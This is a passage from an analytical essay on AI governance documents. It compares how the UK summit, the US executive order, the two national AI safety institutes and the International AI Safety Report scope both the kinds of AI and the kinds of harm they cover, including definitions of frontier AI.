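A better explanation for all three is that the danger depends mainly on what a model can do, which researchers can start to measure in a laboratory before anyone uses the model. A car crash or a wave of job losses depends much more on where people use AI and what they use it for. Voice cloning and disinformation fall between the two because they need both a capable model and a victim or audience, and their marks in the table are mixed.

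The fit isn't perfect, since the UK institute's career-advice experiment showed that researchers can also measure bias in a laboratory. But bias is usually a failure rather than an ability, and the documents are most alike in their concern about AI that is too good at something dangerous.

### Two kinds of breadth

The ten cases suggest measuring a document's breadth in two ways, by how many types of AI it covers and by how many types of harm. People often call one document broader than another without separating the two, but all four combinations of broad and narrow occur.

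| | Few types of harm | Many types of harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Mostly the most capable AI** | The summit's agenda; the US institute's tests | The UK institute's founding paper; the report |
| **Nearly any AI** | The order's rules on critical infrastructure | The executive order as a whole |

The rules on critical infrastructure could apply to any AI, however simple, but they cover only a short list of failures and attacks. Covering such a wide range of AI but so few harms is the least familiar combination.

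Six documents are too few to prove a statistical pattern, especially since many of the same governments and experts worked on them. Better evidence comes from cases where either the range of harms or the range of systems changed and the other stayed roughly the same. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report dropped six of the earlier edition's risk chapters but still covered general-purpose AI, so its range of harms shrank much more than its range of systems.

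Two definitions of frontier AI in 2023 covered different models, even when the potential harm was the same. Four AI companies set up an industry body that July and defined frontier models as those that "exceed" the abilities of the most advanced existing models, Infosecurity Magazine reports. The British government's definition covers models that "match or exceed" them. If the best chatbot on sale in October 2023 could have helped someone make a biological weapon, it would have been a frontier model under the British definition but not under the companies' definition.

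CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* called the British government "precise" in limiting the summit to the safety of foundation models at the research frontier. Strait had thought the term "frontier model" impossible to define. Both views are partly right. The British definition is clear enough for anyone who can rank the models available at the time, but the ranking changes constantly, and including some narrow AI makes the limit less precise.

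The limits on harms and on systems are not always separate within a document. British officials chose which systems to discuss "based on the risks they may pose", so they were willing to include narrow AI for bioengineering but not a narrow hiring tool. The UK institute's condition about high potential for harm works similarly, as does the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which depends partly on dangerous abilities. In these documents, a narrow view of harm can also narrow the range of systems covered. The report's rule instead depends on how many tasks a system can perform and how capable it is, so it excludes a narrow system however much damage that system does.
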